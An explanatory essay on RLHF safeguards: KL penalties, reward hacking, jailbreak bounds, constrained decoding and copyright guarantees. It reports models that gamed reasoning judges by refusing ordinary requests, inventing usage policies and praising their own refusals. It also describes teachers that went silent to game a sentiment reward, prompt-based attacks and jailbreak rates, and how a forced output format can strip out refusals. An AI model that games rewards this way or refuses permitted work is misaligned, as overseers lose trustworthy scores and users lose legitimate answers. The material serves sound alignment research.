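The KL penalty that Kaczér and colleagues tested on bad fine-tuning data is more commonly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training that turned text predictors into assistants such as ChatGPT. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers then train the main model to write answers that score highly. In the usual setup, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, this last stage includes a KL penalty for diverging from a reference model, normally the main model as it was before reward training. Developers add the penalty because the reward model only approximates what people want, and its scores are least reliable on text unlike its training data.

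### The best model under the penalty

Take a single prompt. Write r(y) for the reward of an answer y, q for the reference model and p for the model in training. Training looks for the p that maximises

J(p) = Σ p(y) r(y) − β KL(p ‖ q)

where β is the weight of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution. Define

p*(y) = q(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ q(y) e^(r(y)/β)

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Rearranging this definition gives r(y) = β ln [p*(y)/q(y)] + β ln Z, and substituting that into J gives

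J(p) = β ln Z − β KL(p ‖ p*)

The first term doesn't depend on p. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best model is p*.

The best model therefore multiplies the reference's probability for each answer by a positive number. If the reward is finite, no answer that the reference can produce has probability zero. Neural language models give every token at least a tiny probability, so in practice this applies to every text.

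Suppose that the reference gives an unacceptable answer 1% of the time, and that acceptable answers earn 5β more reward than unacceptable ones. The odds of an unacceptable answer, 1 to 99 under the reference, are smaller by a factor of e⁵ (about 148) under p*, so the probability falls to about 0.0068%. In a billion answers, about 68,000 would still be unacceptable. If other training data had left the reference at 2%, the number would be about 137,000. So the probability of an unacceptable answer still depends on the reference's training data, and is almost proportional to the reference's own probability. Reducing 1% to one in a billion would take a reward gap of about 16β.

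Zhao and colleagues, who trained a second model to search for bad outputs, point out that any model with fewer bad outputs than p* must score lower on J. Near the optimum, reducing bad outputs further therefore works against the training objective. But the drop in J can be very small. In the example, removing U altogether lowers J by only 0.000068β, so a separate rule or filter that removed the remaining bad answers would barely change it.

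The formula also implies that when the reward model gives two answers the same score, both get the same multiplier, so the ratio between them stays as it was in the reference. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studied this with graders that accept some answers that only exploit a flaw in the grading. In one setting, training had made these exploits rarer than they were at the start. Raising the weight of the KL penalty to 0.3 removed this improvement and reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. In another, the exploits completely replaced the good answers, and the reference's mixture would have been much better. The penalty helps only if the reference's mixture of good and bad accepted answers is better than the one training would otherwise reach.

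The result is worse if the reward model mistakenly gives the unacceptable answer more reward than the others. If the difference is 5β, the same calculation shows that answer's probability rising from 1% to 60%. A smaller β strengthens the effect of the reward whether or not the reward is correct.

### Errors with heavy tails

Reward hacking occurs when training achieves a high score without the quality the score is meant to measure. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics of RLHF, lists as one of the most important open problems the question of when optimising an imperfect reward stays safe. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) identified one condition under which a KL penalty gives no protection against reward hacking.

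Kwa and colleagues write the measured reward as r = v + e, where v is the true value of an answer and e is the reward model's error. The outcome depends on how often extreme errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed, like that of financial returns, if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Otherwise it is light-tailed, like that of human heights. They prove that if the reward of the reference model's answers is heavy-tailed, then for any target M and any ε > 0 there is a model whose average reward is above M and whose KL divergence from the reference is below ε.

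The proof constructs such a model by raising the total probability of answers that score above a high threshold t to c/t, for some constant c. These answers contribute at least c to the average reward because each scores above t. For example, suppose the reference's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ and c is 10.

| Threshold t | Chance of exceeding t, reference | Chance of exceeding t, new model | KL divergence | Rényi divergence of order 2 | Max divergence |
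|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10⁹ | 1% | 0.15 | 11.5 | 16.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 18.4 | 29.9 |

In both rows, the average reward rises by at least 10. As the threshold increases, the KL divergence shrinks towards zero, because the extreme answers become rare faster than their log ratio grows. If true value is light-tailed, the extreme scores come almost entirely from errors. The model then has a high average score, but its answers are no better on average than the reference's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

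When the reward is heavy-tailed, Z is infinite and no best model exists, so the formula for p* doesn't help. The theorem shows only that bad models with a low KL divergence and a high reward exist. Training might not produce them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both grow, and then true value might grow too.

### Are real reward errors like this?

For light-tailed rewards, by contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that limiting the KL divergence limits the gain in reward, and that the gain goes to zero as the divergence does. If the error is also independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty makes the true value of the best model grow without limit.

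They therefore measured the rewards that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed, although one model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also ran an automated search for texts with unusually high rewards. The best text scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the reference model would hardly ever write it. A model that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the reference and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. However, there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of the length they used, so they could have missed something far more extreme.

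This is good evidence that catastrophic Goodhart is not common with ordinary reward models, but weaker evidence that the KL penalty works, because the reward model's errors probably aren't independent of true quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) found that training a model too hard on an imperfect reward lowers the true quality of its answers. With independent, light-tailed errors this shouldn't happen, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that answers with large errors also tend to be bad answers. They give a simple case where light tails aren't enough. Suppose the reward model makes large errors on mediocre answers and none on very good or very bad ones. Then the highest scores belong mostly to mediocre answers, and selecting for them gives no benefit, even though the errors average out to zero.

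A developer could also cap the reward, which makes heavy tails impossible. This suits some tasks, but a capped reward would penalise a stock-trading program no more for losing everything than for losing a lot. Capping can also backfire if the developer caps the average reward instead of the reward for each answer. Once the average is near the cap, the easiest way to improve the objective is to reduce the KL divergence, and the model returns to being about as good as the reference.

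Another possibility is to replace the KL divergence. The Rényi divergence of order a, for a > 1, is

D_a(p ‖ q) = [1/(a − 1)] ln Σ p(y)^a q(y)^(1−a)

The Rényi divergence of order a approaches the KL divergence as a approaches 1 and the max divergence as a goes to infinity, so a higher order gives more weight to large ratios. In the table, the order-2 divergence rises as the KL divergence falls, so penalising it would discourage the models that a KL penalty permits. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that a limit on the Rényi divergence keeps the reward finite for many heavy-tailed distributions. Their proof requires tails that shrink at least as fast as e^(−t^θ) for some θ > 0, up to a scale factor, which excludes the 1/t³ in the table. They tested the method on artificially heavy-tailed rewards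 and on token sequences designed to fool the reward model. In both cases, higher orders reduced the extreme rewards and kept the measured reward closer to a more trusted one than a KL penalty did.

### The penalty in recent training runs

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that a KL penalty is useful when the reward model is mediocre, but that there are often better options. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that training with an ordinary reward model gave much better results with the penalty than without it. When the researchers retrained the reward model to score unfamiliar answers cautiously, the penalty was no longer necessary, because the reward model no longer overrated those answers.

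*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared several kinds of regularisation, each at its best strength. Reward training without regularisation was usually only modestly better than no reward training. A KL penalty that kept the model close to a reference model worked fairly well, and periodically replacing the reference with the current model sometimes worked better. A penalty on steep gradients, with no reference model, did best in most tests. Replacing the reference has a drawback if the goal is acceptable outputs and not just higher scores, because each new reference can be further from the original. After many replacements, a small KL divergence implies little about closeness to the model the developer first trusted.

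Early stopping takes even less compute. In the experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, true quality rose and then fell, so a developer could stop at the peak. But to find the peak, the developer needs a better measure of quality than the reward model. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, show how hard this can be. They treated a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard, trained smaller models to imitate its grading, and used the smaller models as judges to train other models. They left out the KL penalty because it had not improved performance.

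Training with judges that gave a score straight away led to ordinary reward hacking. The judge's scores kept rising while the gold standard's scores began to fall, so the gold standard would have shown when to stop. With judges that reasoned before scoring, the gold standard's scores also rose to very high levels, but because the trained model had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that the request broke, and add an assessment that the refusal was appropriate. This strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in a popular test, where an 8-billion-parameter model won about 90% of its creative writing comparisons against Gemini-2.0-flash, a much stronger model. Neither the gold standard's scores nor GPT-4.1's would have given a developer a reason to stop training.

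### When the reference only imitates someone trustworthy

The arguments so far assume that we can trust the reference model but not the reward. But a language model predicts what people would write, and we may trust the people more than the prediction. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that this difference undermines the KL penalty for highly capable models.

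Ordinary training makes the KL divergence from the people to their imitator small, and the penalty makes the divergence from the new model to the imitator small, but together these don't imply that the new model is close to the people. Suppose a trusted person never gives a certain answer and the imitator gives it 0.5% of the time. The divergence from the person to the imitator can be as small as 0.005. If the new model is identical to the imitator, its divergence to the imitator is zero, but its divergence to the person is infinite.

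The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that reasons by Bayes' rule. It considers every computer program that might describe the person's behaviour, gives shorter programs more weight, and discards those that conflict with the data. Suppose an event E has never happened. For every program that imitates the person, a slightly longer one does the same until E happens and then pursues the highest possible reward, so both programs fit the data equally well. If the longer program needs Δ extra bits, its weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the shorter one. The imitator must therefore leave at least that much probability on reward-seeking after E, even if the real person would never behave that way.

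A model trained for reward can exploit this by behaving normally until E happens and then maximising reward. This adds at most about Δ bits to the KL divergence in total, however long the model runs afterwards. If Δ is 20, that is about 14 nats, the natural-log units used here. More training data hardly helps, because there are always simple events that have never happened before. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity.

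Switching to another divergence doesn't solve this problem. The imitator gives every course of action at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeking program gives it, so the max divergence is also at most about Δ bits. Total variation distance, another common measure, is worse. Cohen and colleagues show that when this distance is limited, only reward-maximising actions become more likely, even if the reference imitates the trusted person perfectly.

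### Silence as a strategy

No real model is an ideal Bayesian reasoner, so Cohen and colleagues tested whether a language model has a similar weakness. They used Mixtral-8x7B, an open model without safety training, to play a student in a written conversation. A second copy played the teacher, whose reward was how positive a small sentiment classifier rated the student's replies. They gave the teacher a strict budget for KL divergence from its reference, the original Mixtral, instead of a penalty. The budget was 10 or 20 nats for a whole conversation of 256 tokens.

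The teachers learned to give empty replies. If the teacher is silent, the student tends to be silent too, and the classifier gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5, which was apparently better than risking a sad one. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few empty replies. After those, Mixtral itself would predict more empty replies, so continuing added very little. With a KL budget of 20, the teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which fit more empty replies into the conversation.

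GPT-3.5-turbo compared the transcripts and preferred the original Mixtral to the budget-20 teacher 89% of the time and to the budget-10 teacher 85% of the time. A budget of 10 nats allows behaviour that the reference would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would respond to an unhappy student with repeated silence, so the trained model was probably further from real people than from the reference.

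Longer conversations with the same total budget had at least as high a proportion of empty replies, even though the KL divergence per token was lower. Developers who monitor the average per token could easily miss this. Still, a silent teacher is a mild failure, and the experiment had seven training runs, one of which the team discarded because the teacher had not learned to get much reward. The experiment supports the claim that a model can switch to simple behaviour that people would avoid with only a small increase in KL divergence, but it doesn't test the more alarming claim that the simple behaviour will be a general strategy for maximising reward.

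Cohen and colleagues propose a different reference, based on the principle "Don't do anything I mightn't do". Their imitator keeps a set of hypotheses about the trusted person that are still plausible given the data. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses assigns. If three hypotheses put an action at 20%, 10% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. The probabilities then add up to less than one, and the imitator uses the remainder to ask for help. As long as the true description of the person is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. A model that stays within a KL budget of this imitator is therefore guaranteed to stay within the same budget of the person.

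This would repair the flaw, but nobody knows how to build it. The calculation is intractable, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to substitute a handful of models where mistakes could be catastrophic. The imitator might also ask for help often at first, although Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that the chance of a request goes to zero over time. Even the ideal version depends on data from the trusted person and is only as good as that person's conduct.

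### Unlikely behaviour and the right prompt

For each prompt, the optimum p* gives every bad output some probability. A user who can choose the prompt may be able to increase that probability. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved part, with weight α, and a well-behaved part, with weight 1 − α. They assume that each further sentence the bad part writes adds at least d, on average, to its KL divergence from the good part, so the two remain distinguishable. They score behaviour from −1 to 1 and assume that the bad part's average score is at most some negative number γ, whatever the prompt.

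Under these assumptions, they prove that for any α above zero and any ε > 0, there is a prompt after which the whole model's average score is below γ + ε. The prompt needs at most about

(1/d) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences. The logarithm of α is bad news for any method that only makes behaviour less likely. In experiments with Meta's LLaMA models, Wolf and colleagues estimated d at between 5 and 20 and ln(1/α) at between 18 and 30. With d = 5, making the bad part a million times less likely adds fewer than three sentences to the bound. If the 1% in the earlier example were the weight α, a reward advantage of 5β would add one sentence.

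Generating n answers and releasing the best one adds only (ln n)/d to the bound, which is less than 1.5 sentences for n = 1,000 and d = 5. A fixed instruction at the start of every conversation does better, because the bound then grows in proportion to the instruction's length. The estimated d was five times larger for a model trained with RLHF than for one trained without it, and Wolf and colleagues conjecture that RLHF may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out.

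Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting the length of prompts could act as a safeguard, since better-aligned models need longer prompts to make them misbehave. This works in theory, but the estimates above come to only a handful of sentences, and a chatbot with a limit that short couldn't summarise a letter. A better objection to the theorem is that real models may not divide neatly into two parts. Wolf and colleagues couldn't extract the bad part of a real model, so they measured d using a separately fine-tuned model in its place. The theorem also doesn't cover a model whose bad part has a weight of exactly zero, or a program outside the model that blocks its output.

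Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) reach a similar conclusion from different assumptions in *Mission Impossible*. They assume that the model can still produce the harmful answers after training and that an attacker can shift the output probabilities by a limited amount. The chance of a successful attack then grows with the attacker's strength and the ratio of harmful to safe answers.

### Changing the reference

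Su and colleagues argue that the KL penalty keeps harmful answers available. As p* shows, a model that should refuse a harmful request stays tied to a reference that might comply. Their method, E-RLHF, keeps the same reference model but changes its prompt. For a harmful prompt x, they replace KL(p(· | x) ‖ q(· | x)) with KL(p(· | x) ‖ q(· | x_s)), where x_s is a safer version of x. In their experiments, x_s was the original prompt preceded by a sentence asking for a response in line with community guidelines and ethical standards. The model in training still sees the original prompt. If the added sentence reduced the reference's unacceptable answers from 1% to 0.1%, the 68,000 in the example would fall to about 6,700.

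They tested the idea with a common variant of RLHF that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. They used GPT-3.5-Turbo to identify harmful training prompts, then measured the share of successful attacks, averaged over direct requests and ten kinds of jailbreak.

| Model | HarmBench, attacks that succeeded | AdvBench, attacks that succeeded | Helpfulness score |
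|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 44.5% | 40.1% | 6.3 |
| Ordinary training | 42.0% | 28.4% | 6.8 |
| Training with the safer reference | 37.0% | 20.9% | 6.6 |

The change adds no training overhead, and no kind of attack worked better against the new model than against the ordinarily trained one. The method depends on labelling prompts correctly, because adding the sentence to harmless prompts as well made the model less safe. It also depends on whoever wrote the sentence, and on the reference model having learned to behave better when asked to. Even with the change, more than a third of the attacks on HarmBench succeeded. The safer reference still gives harmful answers some probability, so the model trained against it does too.

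## Can rules be enforced while the text is being generated?

Training with a reward and a KL penalty leaves every unacceptable answer with some probability. Constrained decoding can reduce that probability to zero by using a program to restrict each next token so that the finished text obeys a rule.

The program, or monitor, keeps track of the text as the model writes it. At each step it works out which tokens could come next without making the rule impossible to satisfy. It masks the others, setting their probabilities to zero. It then divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, draws a token and repeats the process for the next token.

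Suppose the output must be a time on the 24-hour clock, such as 14:30, and the model has written "2". For the next token, the model gives "5" a probability of 40%, "3" 30%, "0" 20% and "1" 10%. No time starts with 25, so the monitor masks "5". The remaining probabilities add up to 60%, and dividing each by that total gives "3" a probability of 50%, "0" 33% and "1" 17%.

The monitor has to check whole tokens, which may contain several characters. After "2", the token "3:" is allowed but "3:7" is not. Models have tens of thousands of tokens or more, and testing each one at every step would be slow. *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) describes widely used engines, such as XGrammar and llguidance, that save time by preparing the rule in advance or updating a record of what the text so far allows.

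*Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) contrasts masking with prompting and fine-tuning, which only change how likely a continuation is. If the monitor works correctly, the model cannot write an invalid time such as 25:00, whatever data it was trained on. This guarantee depends on the rule and the program that enforces it.

### Which rules a program can check

The survey *Why is constrained neural language generation particularly challenging?* (Gârbacea and Mei, 2022) distinguishes several kinds of constraint, including rules about words, format, syntax and meaning. A program can check many of the rules about words and format exactly. A finite automaton, a machine that reads text one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed number of states, can check for banned phrases or the format of a phone number. Checking brackets nested to any depth requires a grammar, because a finite automaton cannot keep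 track of an unlimited number of open brackets.

Banning the token "bad" does not ban the word, since the model can still write it as "b" followed by "ad". A monitor that checks characters avoids this problem, but it can't stop an insult made of ordinary words.

Gârbacea and Mei classify toxicity as a matter of meaning, and no program can check it exactly. The same sentence can be a threat in a letter and harmless in a play. Whether a statement is true usually depends on facts outside the text. A developer can instead use a model trained to judge meaning, but that model makes mistakes and has training data of its own.

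Masking would work poorly for harm even with a perfect judge of finished texts. The monitor removes a token only if no acceptable text could follow, and almost any opening can be completed harmlessly. An answer that begins "To poison a reservoir, you would need" might continue "information that I won't provide". The monitor would therefore let a dangerous answer continue until the last point at which it could still become acceptable, and only then force it toward an acceptable ending.

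### Steering without a rule

Between 2019 and 2021, researchers tried softer methods for qualities such as toxicity. PPLM, short for "plug and play language models", used a small classifier to adjust the model's activations before each token, in the direction that made the wanted quality more likely. GeDi used a smaller language model, trained on labelled text, to estimate how well each possible next token fitted the wanted or the unwanted class. DExperts used two extra models, an expert trained on good text and an anti-expert trained on toxic text. If z is the main model's raw score for a token, before conversion to a probability, and z⁺ and z⁻ are the scores from the expert and the anti-expert, DExperts replaced z with

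z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)

where α sets the strength of the steering. A token that the anti-expert favoured became less likely, but its probability never reached zero. All of these methods also depended on the data that trained the extra models.

In *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) describe alignment training such as RLHF as the "de facto method" for making models harmless, but add that it does not guarantee that every output will have a given property. Masking is now the standard way to enforce formats.

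### The ideal filtered model

Kim and colleagues asked what a model should look like if it must always obey a rule but otherwise change as little as possible. Write a(y) for the original model's probability of the text y, and let b(y) be 1 if the rule permits y and 0 if not. The ideal filtered model is

g(y) = a(y) b(y) / Z, with Z = Σ a(y) b(y)

Z is the probability that the original model's output satisfies the rule. Among models whose output always satisfies the rule, g has the smallest KL divergence from the original, −ln Z. It also preserves the ratios between the probabilities of permitted texts. Suppose the original model is 100 times as likely to generate "Potatoes were first cultivated in South America" as "Potatoes were first cultivated in Africa". If the rule permits both sentences, g is also 100 times as likely to generate the first.

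Token masking also enforces the rule, but it doesn't produce g. Suppose a model starts with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time. After A, it reaches a permitted ending only 1% of the time, and after B it always does.

| | Original model | Token masking | Ideal filtered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with A, permitted | 0.9% | 90% | 8.3% |
| Starts with B, permitted | 10% | 10% | 91.7% |
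| Forbidden | 89.1% | 0% | 0% |

The monitor can't mask A, because some permitted texts begin with it. Once the model has chosen A, the monitor moves the whole 90% onto a few endings that the model would rarely have written. Kim and colleagues give the example of a ban on the word "malaria". The ideal filtered model would write fewer sentences that begin "This proliferation of mosquitoes raises the risk of". With masking, the model starts such sentences as often as before and then has to finish them without that word.

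The distortion can be large even with a simple rule. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that writes five random binary digits, under a rule that permits only 00000 and strings starting with 1. The rule permits 17 strings, so g gives each a probability of 1/17, but masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2.

To get g, the monitor would have to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the original model would obey the rule after writing that token. In the example with A and B, this gives 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and dividing 0.009 by their sum gives the 8.3% in the table. But for a real model, the chance of obeying the rule is a sum over an enormous number of continuations.

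Kim and colleagues prove that no fast method can match the ideal filtered model token by token in every case, assuming the standard conjecture that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not to find (P ≠ NP). Their example is a model that writes a logic puzzle and then a guess at its solution, with a rule that permits only correct solutions. The ideal filtered model never starts with an unsolvable puzzle, because no correct solution could follow. A fast method that matched it token by token would therefore have to recognise unsolvable puzzles quickly, which the conjecture rules out.

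Approximations are still possible. Özgü and colleagues drew 1,000 unconstrained texts from a model for each grammar and recorded which ones obeyed it. They then trained a small program, SHIM, to predict whether a text would obey the grammar from its next token and its current position in the grammar. On grammars for logical formulas and database queries, the best versions of SHIM had a KL divergence from g about a fifth to a quarter of masking's. Generation took at most 1.25 times as long as with masking, whereas a method that repeatedly resamples took up to 20 times as long. SHIM only reweights tokens that the monitor allows, so its mistakes can distort the text but can't make it break the rule.

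### GUARD and repeated attempts

Rejection sampling is a simple way to sample from g exactly. It draws whole texts from the original model until one obeys the rule, which takes 1/Z attempts on average. With A and B, that is about nine. When Kim and colleagues asked Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, for 30-token texts containing the word "amazing", only 0.23% qualified, so each success took about 435 attempts.

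Their method, GUARD, first trains a second model, a′, to be close to g. It then draws texts from a′ until one passes. Every text it releases obeys the rule, whatever the training did. Write g′ for the distribution of the released texts and AR for the acceptance rate, the share of drafts from a′ that pass. Kim and colleagues prove that

KL(g ‖ a′) = KL(g ‖ g′) − ln AR

The first term on the right measures how far the released texts are from the ideal, and −ln AR measures the wasted attempts. Neither can be negative, so reducing the left side limits both. For example, if training reduces the left side to 1, at least 37% of drafts pass and the released texts are within a KL divergence of 1 from the ideal.

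In the best version, a′ starts as the original model with an instruction to include the word. Training then repeatedly samples texts from a′ and moves a′ towards g. This raised the acceptance rate for "amazing" from 0.23% to 41.6%, or about 2.4 attempts per accepted text. The instruction alone also produced many passing texts, but they were less varied and tended to use the word near the beginning. In a second experiment, a version of GPT-2 generated stories that were required to have sad openings and very happy endings, and the acceptance rate rose from 0.5% to 30.6%.

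Kim and colleagues suggest using GUARD against jailbreaks but did not test this. Both experiments required the output to include something, but safety usually means keeping something out. In the story experiment, b was a learned sentiment classifier with a cut-off of 0.98, so GUARD guaranteed a high classifier score but not a happy ending. They acknowledge that if b is wrong, an output can satisfy it and still be undesirable.

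The acceptance rate is also an average, so acceptable drafts might still be very rare for a hostile prompt. A practical system would have to abstain after some number of attempts. Instead of applying a rule, a system can also reject texts by comparing them with a safe reference model.

### Enforcing safety in C programs

A grammar can ensure that a program is well formed, but not that it runs safely. *AGDECODE* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) extends masking to three faults in C programs: following a pointer that may lead nowhere, dividing by a number that may be zero, and using a variable before it has a value. Suppose a program requests memory and immediately stores in it 16 divided by a number from the user. The request may have failed and the number may be zero, and no later line can repair either fault. The monitor therefore has to block each risky step unless earlier lines have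 ruled out the problem.

AGDecode represents an unfinished program as a tree with holes for the parts still to come. Hand-written rules attach conditions to parts of the tree, such as that a divisor must not be zero. The system translates the tree and its conditions into logical formulas, and a solver searches for a way to fill the holes without breaking a rule. If there is none, the system blocks the proposed token. Maghera and colleagues prove that, with an ideal solver, their method blocks exactly the tokens that leave no safe way to finish.

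Real solvers sometimes time out. The system can then either reject the token, which preserves the guarantee but blocks some good programs, or accept it provisionally and rely on a later check of the whole program so far. Maghera and colleagues took the second approach in their experiments, which used CodeLlama-13B, an open model for writing code, on 77 tasks adapted from a standard benchmark. Between 22% and 25% of the checks hit the five-second limit. Rejections usually took one or two thousandths of a second, while approvals typically took one to two seconds. Half-written expressions caused most of the timeouts because they can continue in so many ways, so the team recommends checking at the end of each statement instead of at every token.

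The evidence that AGDecode makes programs safer is thin, because the paper gives examples but doesn't report what share of finished programs were safe. In one example, the monitor allowed the program to read from an array after a line that checked the array's pointer, but blocked the read when the team deleted that line. The system also couldn't go back and replace tokens, so if the model was too early in writing the symbol for following a pointer, it almost always got stuck.

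The rules cover only part of C and do not fully model memory, so an approved program may still misuse memory in other ways. Maghera and colleagues also warn that such rules are easy to get wrong. Still, with the stricter setting and correct rules, the guarantee would hold even for a model fine-tuned on insecure code, like the one in Betley and colleagues' experiment. It would cover only the three faults, not the model's harmful answers to other questions.

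### Models that don't write from left to right

Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill in several at each step. Masking invalid tokens separately for each blank doesn't work for them. If the output must be a two-character number, both "1." and ".1" are valid, so a dot is allowed in either blank. A model that fills both blanks at once might put a dot in each, which gives "..".

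*Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) solves this for any rule that a finite automaton can express. At each step, the model predicts every blank independently. The algorithm works backwards from the end of the text and, for each state of the automaton, adds up the probabilities of all the permitted ways to finish from there. It then draws a complete permitted text with the correct probability. This resembles the exact sums in Miller and colleagues' tensor networks, but it works with existing neural models because the predictions within a step are independent.

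The tests used function calls, which are commands that a model sends to other software. On one benchmark, the method raised the accuracy of an open model, Dream-7B, from 63.9% to 71.5% when the model chose the most likely tokens, and from 22.3% to 69.0% when it sampled at random. In a separate speed test, the faster version of the algorithm added only 4% to the running time.

On small sudoku puzzles, accuracy rose from 36.4% to 92.4%, although the automaton enforced only the layout and the digits already given. An automaton for all the rules of sudoku would have been exponentially larger. An arithmetic game was small enough for the automaton to allow only correct sums that reached the target, so every answer was right.

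The method produces the ideal filtered distribution within each step but not over the whole generation. *Twist, Don't Tilt* (Thimmaiah, Marinov and colleagues, 2026) measured the remaining bias and showed that, for the same class of rules, the correction can be calculated exactly.

### What masking costs

Researchers disagree about whether masking makes models reason worse. Most measurements concern formats such as JSON, a standard way to pass data between programs. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested ten models on mathematics, science, logic and writing. For the six open models, simply asking for a format lowered accuracy on the reasoning tasks by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and they attribute 1.6 points to masking. Most of the loss disappeared when the models reasoned freely first and formatted the answer afterwards.

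Three newer commercial models lost little or no accuracy when asked for a specific format. But one of them, GPT-5.4-nano, scored 59 points lower on competition mathematics when the system enforced XML, another data format. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) disagrees with Lee and colleagues about the cause of such losses and attributes them to the decoder rather than the request for a format.

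Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that masking does no harm if the comparison is fair. In their proof, masking divides the probabilities of the permitted tokens at each step by their sum, which is at most one. No permitted text therefore becomes less likely, including the correct answer if the rule permits it. In their experiments on eleven open models, constrained models did at least as well as unconstrained ones when both had the same prompt and expected format.

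This is consistent with the distortion described earlier, because masking can be harmless compared with the original model and still be much worse than the ideal filtered model. In the example with A and B, masking leaves texts that start with B exactly as likely as before, while the ideal filtered model makes them about nine times as likely.

Scoring probably explains part of the disagreement. Nguyen and colleagues count a correct answer in the wrong format as wrong, whereas Lee and colleagues tried to recover it from the text. The first measure matters more to a company whose software crashes on invalid JSON. The proof also treats the model's reasoning as fixed. Nguyen and colleagues accept that the mask can help or hurt if it applies to the reasoning too. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that a small model forced to reason inside a rigid format may produce a wrong answer in valid form.

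Other results are just as mixed. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites one study in which strict enforcement reduced accuracy by up to 8.7 points, and another that found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. Unrelated settings can affect accuracy far more. Verma raised one model's score on school mathematics from 0.08% to 93.18% just by increasing the maximum answer length from 8 to 1,024 tokens.

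A developer can also train the model with the mask on. *GrammarRL* (2026) does this with reinforcement learning. It scores complete texts written under the mask, so the model can learn to avoid openings that lead to low-scoring texts. It also includes a KL penalty for diverging from a fixed reference model, which brings back some dependence on that model's training data, but the mask still enforces the grammar.

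### Harmful texts that obey the rule

A valid JSON file can still contain instructions for making a poison. Dang and Ermon warn that their method could help someone generate valid but malicious commands or database queries. *Decode-Time Grammars* also notes that masking doesn't guarantee that a program does what it should, or even that the text ends. A model might keep opening brackets until it reaches the length limit, leaving unfinished text that breaks the rule.

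Masking can make a safe model less safe. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 99% of the time and otherwise answers with a numbered list of steps. If the required format allows only a numbered list of steps, the monitor blocks every refusal, and the probability of a harmful answer rises from 1% to 100%. The ideal filtered model would also always give the harmful answer, since b permits only the list. This is a particular danger when a service lets users supply their own formats, because an attacker may then write the rule. The service could reduce the risk by requiring every format to allow a refusal.

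## Can a proof bound how far outputs stray from a safe model?

A program can check an output's format, but not whether a paragraph comes from a novel or whether a medical chatbot is explaining tax fraud. For problems like these, a developer may have a safe model that would very rarely produce the unwanted text, because its training data contained nothing like it. If the developer can prove that a system's outputs stay close to the safe model's, the proof also limits how often the system produces that text, whatever data the rest of the system was trained on.

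### Near access-freeness

Researchers first worked out this idea for copyright. To prove infringement in the United States, a plaintiff must show that the defendant had access to a work and produced something substantially similar to it, so two poets who independently write the same poem don't infringe each other's copyright. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) builds on this principle. It defines a model as k-near access-free if, for every prompt and every copyrighted work, the model diverges by at most k bits from a safe model trained without that work. The model itself may have trained on all of the works.

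Each bit of max divergence allows one doubling, so for a model p and a safe model q the usual bound becomes

p(U | x) ≤ 2ᵏ × q(U | x)

Here U is the set of texts that are substantially similar to the work. A model that has never seen a particular novel could write a page of it only by chance, and the probability of that shrinks exponentially with the length of the passage. Suppose this probability is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. With k = 10, the probability under p is at most 2⁻⁹⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻²⁸. The inequality holds for every possible U, so using it doesn't require a definition of "substantially similar".

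The bound gives no protection if the safe model would copy the work too. When a user pastes a poem into the prompt and asks the model to repeat it, any competent model, including the safe one, will do so, and q(U | x) is close to one. Vyas and colleagues think the bound should allow this. They compare it to pasting a text into a word processor, where nobody would blame the software for the copying.

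### Combining two models that saw different works

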